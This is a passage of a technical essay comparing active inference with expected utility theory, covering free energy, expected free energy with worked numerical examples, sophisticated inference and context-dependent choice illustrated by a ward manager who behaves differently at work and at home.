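# Active inference as a description of context-dependent action and belief, and its relation to utility theory

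## The basic ideas: prediction, free energy and utility

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues have developed it since the 2000s. Under the theory, an agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce its observations. Perception, learning and action all reduce free energy, a measure of how badly this model fits what the agent observes. The model represents goals as a kind of belief. If an agent wants to be warm, its model gives a high probability to feeling warm. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, represents beliefs with a probability distribution and desires with a separate utility function. This difference matters most for agents whose actions and beliefs change with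 the situation, because it is hard to identify a single fixed set of desires for such an agent.

### One person in two situations

A hospital ward manager corrects her colleagues' mistakes on the spot, but at home she lets her brother's mistakes pass, even the expensive ones. Her beliefs change too. She takes silence for agreement on the ward but for anger at the family table. A modeller could give her a single set of desires and try to explain the rest by the different facts of ward and home, or give her two sets of desires and a switch between them. Active inference models usually treat the situation itself as a hidden state that she has to infer, and make her expectations and habits depend on what she infers.

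A behaviour, belief or value is contextually activated if it influences an agent only in situations of a certain kind. For example, the manager's habit of correcting people influences her on the ward but not at her brother's table. Proponents of shard theory, an account of how learning agents acquire values, describe human values in general as contextually activated.

Psychologists long treated such variation as noise around a person's true level of friendliness or aggression. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that much of it is a stable pattern of responses to particular situations. Their evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five kinds of social situation, such as teasing by another child or a warning from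 an adult. The researchers then scored each child against the norm for that situation, to remove differences that most children share, such as being angrier when teased than when praised. If only noise remained, a child's profile of scores in one sample of encounters would not resemble the profile in a separate sample. For one child the two profiles correlated at 0.89. This child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, and less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. For a second child the correlation was 0.49. Both children are illustrations, so we can conclude from them that strong patterns exist, but not how common they are.

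Recent work adds that how a person perceives a situation matters as well as the situation itself. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary personality states. The rest is variation within each person from moment to moment, though some of that is presumably measurement error. The paper's own data come from standardised online group sessions with 189 people and reports from the daily lives of 1,596 people. Even in the sessions, where everyone faced much the same circumstances, people's perceptions of the situation were associated with their behaviour and feelings. In daily life, some of these associations changed in size or reversed direction with company, place and activity. A model of the ward manager therefore has to include both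 her actual situation and her perception of it.

### Expected utility and the common setting

An expected utility maximiser has a probability distribution and a separate utility function, and picks the option with the highest average utility. Suppose the manager gives a corrected mistake a utility of 10, a quarrel −20 and silence 0. On the ward she puts the chance of a quarrel at 0.1. Speaking up is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she speaks. At home she puts the chance at 0.5, so speaking up is worth −5 and she keeps quiet. Her desires are the same in both places, so she acts differently only because her beliefs differ.

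The numbers for utility need some basis, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found one in preferences between lotteries, options that bring each of several outcomes with a known probability. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concerns a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, its utility is 0.75. The method works for every agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

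- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both.

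Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some function u exists such that the agent ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = Σ_k p_k u(O_k),

where the outcome O_k has probability p_k. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem concerns what an observer can write down about an agent's choices, and the agent need not calculate anything. Nor do real people always comply. Many prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 that both options share in the first case and both lack in the second, so the pair violates independence.

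In most choices, unlike in lotteries, the agent isn't given the probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers these choices. Savage separated states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. If an agent's preferences meet his axioms, one can derive from them both a probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes. One axiom requires that the ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state is actual. If the ward manager values a blunt exchange at work but dislikes one at home, then "a blunt exchange" is too coarse a description of an outcome, and a theorist has to include the place in it.

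To compare theories of agents one also needs a common setting, and the usual one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a formal model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. It consists of hidden states s, actions a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that an action leads from one state to another, the probability P(o | s) of each observation in each state, and in the standard version a reward for each state and action. Since the agent never sees the state, it keeps a probability distribution b over states and updates it after each action and observation:

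b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum is the agent's forecast of where its action has led, and the factor in front corrects that forecast using what the agent then observes. For the manager, the hidden state could include whether a conversation is about work or family, and whether the other person is angry. If the other person is silent, the manager can treat that silence as evidence about both.

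A utility maximiser in this setting seeks the highest expected total reward. An active inference agent can have the same states, actions and probabilities, but it has a prior preference instead of a reward. This is a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the preferred ones. In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions under consideration, whereas in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, it is a rule that maps the agent's current state, or its beliefs about that state, to an action.

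### Predictive coding

The other root of active inference is a theory of perception. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that seeing involves unconscious inference. For example, the brain treats an object's relative smallness as a clue to distance, and the viewer simply sees depth. Predictive coding is a modern form of this idea. It holds that each level of the brain's sensory system predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level sends back the error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed, and the higher level uses it to correct its estimate. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a model of the visual cortex that works this way. It reproduced a known oddity, that some visual cells respond less when a line extends beyond the region they cover. The evidence for predictive coding remains strongest in perception, and neuroscientists disagree about which cells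 would carry the predictions and which the errors.

How far an error moves a belief depends on precision, the confidence attached to a belief or a prediction error, which for a bell-shaped distribution is the inverse of its variance. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with precision 1, and reads 24 on a thermometer, with precision 3. The best new estimate is

20 + [3 / (3 + 1)] × (24 − 20) = 23.

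With an old thermometer of precision 1, the estimate would move only to 22. By the same rule, a glimpse at dusk should shift a belief less than the same glimpse at noon.

The person in the room can also open a window until the thermometer reads 20, rather than revise her estimate. Either way, the mismatch between prediction and observation disappears. Active inference starts from the idea that perception and action are two ways of reducing this mismatch, perception by changing beliefs and action by changing the world.

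### Surprisal and variational free energy

The general measure of mismatch is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation, −ln p(o). Surprisal is 0 for an observation with a probability of 1, 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.605 at 0.01. The term does not refer to a feeling, and Kenny (2025) points out in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that the observations include signals from the viscera and joints that people seldom notice.

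Surprisal is hard to compute. To find p(o) the agent would have to add up the probability of the observation together with every possible state of the world, and for a brain that sum is far too long. Variational free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. The agent takes some approximate belief q(s) about the hidden state and evaluates

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where E_q stands for the average over states, weighted by the agent's own belief. The generative model supplies p(o, s) directly, so the long sum drops out. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the rearrangement that explains why the substitute works:

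F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the agent's belief with the correct posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so F is never less than surprisal and equals it exactly when the belief is correct. Machine learning researchers use the negative of F, called the "evidence lower bound", to train generative models.

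A small case makes this concrete. The manager's phone shows an unknown number, and she thinks it equally likely that the call is about work or about family. A work caller opens formally with probability 0.8, a family caller with probability 0.2. The caller opens formally. Her model gave this a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprisal is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. If she ignores the greeting and leaves her belief at 0.5/0.5, then

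F = 0.5 (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) + 0.5 (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) = 0.916.

Bayes' rule gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for a work call. At the belief 0.8/0.2,

F = 0.8 (ln 0.8 − ln 0.4) + 0.2 (ln 0.2 − ln 0.1) = 0.693.

The 0.223 that she saves is the divergence between her old belief and the correct one.

One can also divide free energy into complexity and inaccuracy, the two costs that *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), an application of active inference to how people read visual displays, uses to interpret it. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior, D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)]. Inaccuracy is −E_q[ln p(o | s)], the average surprisal of the observation given the states that the agent now believes in. For the phone call the figures are these:

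| Belief (work/family) | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8/0.2 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1/0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

With these numbers, becoming certain that the call is about work gives the same free energy as ignoring the greeting. The best belief fits the evidence without moving further from the prior than the evidence warrants.

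Predictive coding is a special case of free energy minimisation. According to *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), predictive coding schemes minimise free energy by minimising precision-weighted prediction error. In the thermometer example, when the distributions are bell-shaped and the spread of the belief stays constant, free energy for an estimate μ is ½[3(24 − μ)² + (μ − 20)²] plus a constant. The part that depends on μ falls from 24 at the old estimate of 20 degrees to its minimum of 6 at 23 degrees.

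The manager cannot bring her free energy below her surprisal of 0.693 by changing her beliefs, because surprisal depends only on her model and what she has observed. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) explains that an agent that can act can change the surprisal itself by choosing what to sample. For example, if an animal's model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.9 and a high one 0.1, a high reading has a surprisal of 2.303, however well the animal understands its cause. If the animal moves into the shade and cools down, surprisal falls to 0.105. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) also includes learning, in which the agent changes the model's parameters and therefore the probabilities of later observations.

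The animal's 0.9 is an unusual belief because it reflects what the animal needs to stay alive. On a hot plain at noon, a detached forecaster would expect a high temperature. The animal's belief drives behaviour because it does not change in response to the local evidence. Expected utility theory would include the animal's need for a normal temperature in its utility function, without letting it affect the forecast.

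### Movement and decision

Writers use the name "active inference" for two different accounts of action, one of which concerns movement. On this account, when the manager raises her arm, her brain predicts the sensations her muscles and joints would produce if the arm were already up. Because the arm is still down, there is a prediction error, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction. Kenny describes all action as ultimately of this kind, with hormone release as the counterpart of movement inside the body, and notes that this description needs no separate goals, rewards or utilities. The process works only if the prediction persists until the arm has moved, since otherwise the brain would conclude that the arm is down.

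The manager cannot decide by reflex whether to ring her brother tonight or wait until Sunday. She also cannot compute the free energy of the observations each plan would lead to, because she has not made them yet. In active inference, the agent instead predicts the observations that each plan, or policy, would bring, and uses them to calculate the policy's expected free energy. This score is lower when the predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences more closely and when the agent expects to learn more. The agent favours the policies with the lowest scores.

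The mathematics also differs, since models of movement usually run in continuous time and correct one prediction from moment to moment, while models of decision usually have discrete states and steps, as in a POMDP, and compare alternatives. Scoring plans by expected free energy is also an additional assumption. Kenny derives perception and action without it, from one divergence between the agent's predictions and its model, and finds that for action the result differs from a free energy score of this type by a term that favours spread-out predictions. Evidence that reflexes fulfil predictions about the body would therefore lend little support to any particular way of scoring plans, which is the part of active inference that competes with expected utility.

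### The free energy principle and the theory of agents

The free energy principle is the claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Active inference is a theory of agents, based on this much broader principle. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out the argument for the principle step by step.

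The argument begins with a system that settles into a characteristic range of states and stays there while energy flows through it, as a living body or the convection cells in a heated liquid do. The theorist divides all states into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket, so that internal and external states influence each other only through the boundary. Because the system keeps returning to its characteristic states, its motion has a component that runs from improbable states towards probable ones, which have lower surprisal. For each state of the boundary, the theorist then pairs the most likely internal state with a probability distribution over external states, and treats the internal state as encoding that distribution. Under some further assumptions, the internal states move as if they were reducing variational free energy.

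The conclusion is about how one can describe such a system, and it does not require a convection cell to have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Friston's group accepts this reading. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents the principle as an answer to the question "if things exist, what must they do?" and compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which describes motion but gives no instructions for producing it. The paper states that the principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable, which has led to doubts about whether it can be tested at all. A modeller gets a falsifiable theory by committing to a specific generative model for a specific creature.

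The history of the subject explains some of the confusion between the two. In the early 2000s Friston connected predictive coding with variational free energy as a theory of the brain. A 2006 paper with James Kilner and Lee Harrison made the wider argument informally. It said that living things must resist disorder, so they must keep their long-run average surprisal low, and that free energy is a bound on surprisal that they can actually reduce. Papers on action followed from about 2009, and over the next decade models of agents shifted their emphasis from movement to the choice between policies. The principle developed separately, as Friston and others restated the informal argument in terms of the physics of random systems from 2012. Markov blankets became central to it in 2013, and a long monograph of 2019 gave the most developed version. Millidge and colleagues class both predictive coding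 and active inference as "process theories" that turn the principle into concrete algorithms. They report that the principle's assumptions were still under substantial dispute among specialists in 2021.

Kenny goes further and separates active inference from the free energy principle, arguing that an engineer can build an active inference agent without appealing to the principle. The engineer writes down a model with discrete hidden states and uses standard approximations to infer the present and predict the future. If that is right, a reader can doubt the free energy principle and still use active inference. A reader can also accept the principle and doubt a particular active inference model. A theorem about all self-maintaining systems would be true of the ward manager whatever she did at work and at home, but a model that predicts her silence at her brother's table has to specify hidden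 states, probabilities and preferences, and any of these can be wrong.

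## How an active inference agent chooses what to do

To choose what to do, an agent needs a rule for ranking its options in addition to hidden states, probabilities and preferences. Karl Friston, Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa, Noor Sajid and their colleagues have worked out the standard rule, mostly for agents in a POMDP. On their account, an agent chooses by inference. It treats its own policy as another hidden variable and infers which policy it is pursuing, assuming that it pursues policies with low expected free energy. It then performs the action it most expects itself to perform.

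### Preferences as a prior over outcomes

For example, a hungry animal that can observe either food or no food might have a prior preference that gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) call this an optimism bias in the agent's model, which makes the agent see courses of action that lead to food as more plausible.

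For each policy π, the animal also has a forecast, q(o | π), of how probable each outcome o is if it follows that policy. The forecast changes with the policy and the evidence, while the preference, p*(o), is the same for every policy. As Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) explain in *pymdp*, a paper on a software library for building such agents, preferences matter only when the agent evaluates policies, because only future outcomes are still uncertain. The preference therefore does not make the animal see food that isn't there.

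Modellers can translate between preferences and utilities. *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) sets the utility of an outcome equal to ln p*(o). For the animal, food then has a utility of −0.105 and no food has a utility of −2.303, a gap of 2.197. Only the gap matters, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities once the modeller rescales them to sum to 1. A gap of 3 would make the preferred outcome about 20 times as probable as the other.

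### Two forms of expected free energy

Expected free energy resembles variational free energy, with two changes. It is an average over the observations that a policy could bring, and its model contains the agent's preferences in place of a neutral forecast of outcomes. For a policy π and one future step,

G(π) = E_q(o, s | π)[ln q(s | π) − ln p*(o, s)],

where q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state s, and p*(o, s) is the generative model with the preferences built in. If a policy has several steps, the agent adds up their scores.

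Proponents usually rewrite G in one of two ways. *EcoNet* (2025), an application to the management of household energy, gives both:

G(π) = D_KL[q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)] + E_q(s | π)[H[p(o | s)]]

G(π) = −E_q(o | π)[D_KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]] − E_q(o | π)[ln p*(o)]

The upper line is risk plus ambiguity. The lower line is minus information gain minus expected log preference. The four terms have these meanings:

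- Risk: the divergence between the outcomes the agent forecasts and the outcomes it prefers.
- Ambiguity: how uncertain the outcome would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. H stands for entropy, −Σ p ln p, the usual measure of uncertainty. Friston and FitzGerald's paper gives a noisy discotheque as an example of an ambiguous state.
- Information gain: how far the agent expects the outcome to move its beliefs about the hidden state, on average.
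- Expected log preference: the average of ln p*(o) over the forecast outcomes, which is expected utility if ln p*(o) is the utility.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains why the two lines agree. Information gain equals the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome, H[q(o | π)], minus ambiguity. Risk equals −H[q(o | π)] minus expected log preference. Adding ambiguity to risk combines the two entropies into minus the information gain, which gives the lower line. The agent's curiosity therefore comes partly from the ambiguity term and partly from the risk term, which is lower when the forecast outcomes are more varied.

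### A worked example

Suppose the animal has two options. Option A is a place where food turns up at random on 70 per cent of visits. The animal already knows this, so it learns nothing from a visit. Option B is a patch that is either always full or always empty, with equal probability, so the animal can find out which in a single visit.

For option A, risk is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. Ambiguity is the entropy of a 0.7/0.3 chance, which is 0.611, so the total is 0.765. The other form gives the same total because information gain is zero and expected log preference is 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.765.

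For option B, risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Ambiguity is zero because the state of the patch determines the outcome, so the total is 0.511. The other form gives the same total. A visit takes the animal from even odds to certainty about the patch, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693. Expected log preference is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 = −1.204, and 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. The animal favours option B, although option A has the higher chance of food.

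The table shows the same calculation for an animal with no preference and for one with a sharper preference. The two forms appear to differ by 0.001 in the last row because of rounding.

| Preference (food/none) | Option | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | A | 0.082 | 0.611 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5/0.5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
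| 0.9/0.1 | A | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0 | −0.765 | 0.765 |
| 0.9/0.1 | B | 0.511 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.99/0.01 | A | 0.778 | 0.611 | 0 | −1.389 | 1.389 |
| 0.99/0.01 | B | 1.614 | 0 | 0.693 | −2.308 | 1.614 |

With the sharper preference, the animal favours option A. Choosing B lowers its chance of food by 0.2, which reduces B's value by 0.2 times the gap in log preference between food and no food. The information from B adds 0.693 to its value whatever the animal prefers. The ranking therefore switches when 0.2 times the gap equals 0.693, at a gap of 3.466, or a preference of about 0.97 for food. Unlike in expected utility theory, the unit of utility matters here, because the agent weighs log preference against information on a common scale.

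Under the original preference, certain food scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A patch that is always full or always empty, with a 0.9 chance of being full, scores 0, because the forecast for it matches the preference exactly and it has no ambiguity. So, less intuitively, the animal would also give up a tenth of its chance of food to learn something, even if it never returned to the patch and could never use what it learned.

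The calculation assumes preferences over outcomes, but some models define them over hidden states instead, and the two can give different results. Suppose a patient's thermometer always reads normal. She puts the chance of a fever at 0.5, and her preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a normal temperature. Her risk over states is 0.511, but her risk over outcomes is zero, because her preferred states would produce the same readings. Da Costa and Parr's paper shows that risk over states always equals risk over outcomes plus the divergence between what the agent would infer from an outcome and what its preferred model would imply. When that divergence is close to zero, modellers can use either version. Heins and colleagues set it to zero in their software and compute information gain and expected log preference.

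### From scores to choices

The agent turns scores into probabilities with a softmax rule:

q(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ_π′ exp(−γG(π′)).

The parameter γ is the precision of the agent's beliefs about policies, or its confidence that it will follow the best one. With the 0.9/0.1 preference, the animal's probability of choosing option B is 0.5 if γ is 0, 0.563 if γ is 1, and 0.983 if γ is 16, the default in *pymdp*. Precision changes how consistently the animal takes the better option, but never which option is better. A sharper preference can reverse the ranking, as in the table.

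In the full rule, the agent can also have a habit, which is a baseline probability for each policy regardless of its consequences. The agent also considers how well each policy explains what it has observed so far, measured by the policy's variational free energy. For example, an animal that seems to be halfway down a path to the river has evidence that its policy is to go to the river.

The agent can also infer precision. In the 2017 model by Friston and colleagues, precision rises when recent observations shift the agent's beliefs towards policies with lower expected free energy, and falls when they shift those beliefs the other way. So an animal becomes more decisive when things go better than it expected. The paper links these changes to the brain chemical dopamine, because the quantity that updates precision resembles the reward prediction errors that many neuroscientists think dopamine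 cells signal. The link to dopamine is a hypothesis, and the softmax rule does not depend on it.

Finally, the agent chooses a single action. For each possible first action, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that begin with that action, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the ward manager gives a probability of 0.4 to "ring now, then apologise", 0.3 to "wait, then ring" and 0.3 to "wait, then write". The most probable policy begins with ringing, but she waits, because the two policies that begin with waiting have a total probability of 0.6.

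This pooling can protect an agent from a bad ranking. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares agents with and without goal shaping, meaning preferences for intermediate steps as well as for the final goal. At some point in their training, agents without goal shaping ranked policies that failed the task above policies that solved it. Risk was the main reason. If an agent has no preference about an intermediate step, a vague forecast matches its flat preference better than a confident one, so policies it has seldom tried have low risk. The agents avoided complete failure only because they did not take their action from the single most probable policy. Designers who specify a preference only for the goal may therefore get more exploration than they intended.

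### Fixed sequences and sophisticated inference

A standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions, such as "left, left, right", because it treats its policy as a hidden variable. It needs a list of hypotheses about what it is doing, and for each one it keeps a separate forecast of the states it will pass through. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, the list has more than a million sequences. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent stop evaluating a sequence once its score is much worse than the best so far. They cite evidence that people planning ahead also abandon a line of thought when it leads to a large loss. They add that this shortcut is not enough for very long plans.

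Fixed sequences have another weakness, even when the list is short. The agent can replan after every observation, but it ignores this when it plans. Suppose the animal has two moves, and only the second can bring food. The food is in either the left patch or the right patch, with equal probability. On its first move, the animal can rest or climb a hill to see where the food is. Climbing is unpleasant and lowers the log preference by 1 compared with resting. On its second move, it can try the left patch, the right patch or option A, and its preference is 0.99/0.01.

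With fixed sequences, "climb, then left" brings food only half the time, because the animal goes left whatever it sees from the hill. The second move scores 1.614, as it does in "climb, then right", so option A is the best second move, at 1.389, whether the animal climbs or rests. Climbing adds 1 to the score and the information it brings subtracts only 0.693, so the animal rests. If the animal can plan to go wherever it sees food, the second move after climbing scores only −ln 0.99 = 0.010. Climbing then totals 1 − 0.693 + 0.010 = 0.317, against 1.389 for resting, so the animal climbs.

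Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced a way for agents to plan like this. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about beliefs, its own or another's. For each action, a sophisticated agent works out what it could observe next, what it would then believe, and what it would do with that belief. With b for the current belief and b_o for the belief after action a and observation o, the score is

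G(b, a) = risk + ambiguity + Σ_o q(o | b, a) Σ_a′ q(a′ | b_o) G(b_o, a′).

Here risk and ambiguity refer to the next step, and q(a′ | b_o) is the probability that the agent would choose a′ if it held the belief b_o. The agent applies the formula again to each later action until it reaches its planning horizon, the number of moves it looks ahead. To limit the search, the agents in the paper's simulations ignored branches with a probability below 1/16.

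The formula closely resembles the Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses this resemblance to solve the problem with value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. As the softmax parameter approaches infinity, the agent always picks the action with the lowest score. According to the paper, the value a modeller assigns to the end of the planning horizon affects how much the agent explores.

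Friston and his co-authors tested deeper planning on a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares. Some squares gave a mild shock, and the rat preferred to be near the centre. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck beside a barrier of shock squares near the centre, because every short excursion scored worse than staying put. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path, which occasionally led away from the centre. The rat knew where the shocks were, so the simulation is evidence that looking further ahead helps, but little evidence that planning for a change of belief does. In a T-shaped maze with a mildly unpleasant but informative cue, only the sophisticated rat went to the cue, though the other rat also looked only one move ahead.

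### Sophisticated plans from epistemic priors

Work from 2026 separates these factors and obtains sophisticated plans without a tree search. It starts from epistemic priors, which are additions to the generative model that make informative futures more probable. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses two of them:

p̃(π) = exp(H[q(s | π)]) and p̃(s) = exp(−H[q(o | s)]).

The prior over policies favours policies that keep many future states possible, and the prior over states favours states that produce clear observations. If the agent minimises ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model, each policy's score is minus its expected free energy, minus a penalty for departing from what the agent has learned about its environment, plus the log of any prior habit. A softmax of these scores gives the probability of each policy. Planning and perception become the same calculation,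 because both minimise variational free energy. This result depends on the exact form of the priors, which the modeller chooses so that expected free energy will appear.

Epistemic priors give an agent a reason to look for information, but a sophisticated plan must also use that information, so its actions must depend on the states the agent might reach. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) therefore have the agent form one joint belief about future states and actions. This belief shows what the agent would do in each state, as a search tree does.

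The Reactivity Maze, built to test this, has a ring of five positions, two of which could be the goal. Reaching the right one earns a reward of 1, while a safe area earns 0.33. A cue reveals the goal, but visiting it takes a step, and the agent then resumes from a random position on the ring, from which no fixed sequence of moves works reliably. The agent also controls a setting that determines how likely its moves are to succeed rather than land it in the safe area. Each planner played 100 episodes.

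| Planner | Visited the cue | Best outcome | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors, actions depend on states | 100% | 98% | 0.967 |
| Sophisticated inference (tree search) | 100% | 95% | 0.927 |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | 100% | 1% | −0.060 |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed sequences | 55% | 12% | 0.065 |
| No epistemic priors, actions depend on states | 0% | 44% | −0.120 |

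The difference between 98 and 95 per cent is within the margin of error. The planner whose actions could not depend on states is the most informative case, because it went to the cue every time and then could not use what it had learned. Both it and the standard planner earned less than the 0.33 they could have earned by heading for the safe area. A simpler planner without epistemic priors did that in every episode. In this maze, then, the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from making later actions depend on later states, and tree search is only one way to do that. Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that their method is faster.

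The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence that agents need a separate drive for information. In these experiments, the planner planned as if its later actions could depend on the goal's position whether or not it visited the cue, so without epistemic priors it had no reason to visit it. A reward maximiser that kept track of its own future beliefs would calculate that visiting the cue leads to a higher reward.

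### Curiosity without an added bonus

Any agent that learns has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring to find out more. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward, for example for visiting unfamiliar states, and then have to decide how large to make it. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that expected free energy removes the need for such ad hoc bonuses. It combines curiosity and goal-seeking in one quantity, and its formula gives one unit of information the same weight as one unit of log preference.

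In the food example, after one visit to option B the animal knows the state of the patch and has nothing more to learn. If the patch is full, B now scores 0.105 and the animal keeps returning. If it is empty, B scores 2.303 and the animal switches to option A. This approach is appealing because the animal explores while it is uncertain and stops when it isn't, without a programmed schedule.

Agents can also be curious about the model itself. Proponents call information about the model's parameters novelty, and information about hidden states salience. In another simulation in *Sophisticated Inference*, the rat did not know which squares of the maze gave shocks and had no preference about where to be. With a novelty term in its score, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Without the information terms, it went back to its starting square after one move and stayed there. The comparison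 confirms that the information terms cause the exploration. It doesn't test active inference against a utility maximiser with something to gain from exploring, because the rat without these terms was already safe and had no other preferences to satisfy.

The paper acknowledges a related difference between active inference agents and reinforcement learning agents that plan over their own beliefs. The reinforcement learning agents value information for the reward it will help them obtain, whereas expected free energy also gives value to information the task does not require. Seeking such information may help a young animal in a new territory, which may later use what it learns now, but it may waste time for a robot with one urgent job.

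The claim that no bonus is needed also has limits. A designer who uses expected free energy chooses how sharp the preferences are instead of a weight for exploration, but the choice has much the same effect. Raising the preference for food from 0.9 to 0.99 was enough to end the animal's interest in option B. The balance between exploration and reward is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong if the sharpness comes from data about a real animal, but if a designer picks the sharpness to get good behaviour, it is as much a tuning parameter as the size of a bonus.

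Curiosity also has no effect on the agent's choice in models where outcomes depend linearly on hidden states, with Gaussian noise of constant size, because every policy brings the same information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* shows that information gain matters again if the noise varies with the state, as when an animal sees better from some places than from others.

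In large learned systems, engineers often do not calculate information gain. The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) plans inside a neural network model of its environment and uses the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors to estimate how much it could learn. Reinforcement learning researchers have used similar measures as exploration bonuses, so at this scale active inference and reinforcement learning differ mainly in their justification for the disagreement term.

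## How the framework describes action that depends on context

The agents described so far have a single preference that is the same in every situation. A model of the ward manager, who corrects mistakes at work but lets them pass at home, has to let the situation affect her behaviour. It can do this in five ways. She can infer which situation she is in, prefer different outcomes in each, have different habits in each, rely on habit more in some than in others, or pursue goals set by a higher level of her model. One model can combine all five.

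### Inferring the context

An active inference agent updates its belief about the context as it does its belief about any other hidden state. If c is the present context and c′ the previous one, the belief is

q(c) ∝ p(cue | c) Σ_c′ p(c | c′) q(c′).

Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, built a model of behaviour around this kind of inference.

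Suppose the manager is at home when a colleague rings. She is certain that she was in the family context a moment ago, and she expects a context to persist from one remark to the next with probability 0.9. A formal remark has a probability of 0.8 in the work context and 0.2 in the family context. After one formal remark, her probability for the work context is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31,

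and after a second it is 0.68. Her behaviour is a mixture of what she would do in each context, weighted by these probabilities:

q(π) = Σ_c q(π | c) q(c).

If she corrects a mistake with probability 0.9 at work and 0.1 at home, she corrects the caller with probability 0.35 after the first remark and 0.64 after the second. The model therefore predicts a lag during which she still behaves partly as she does at home.

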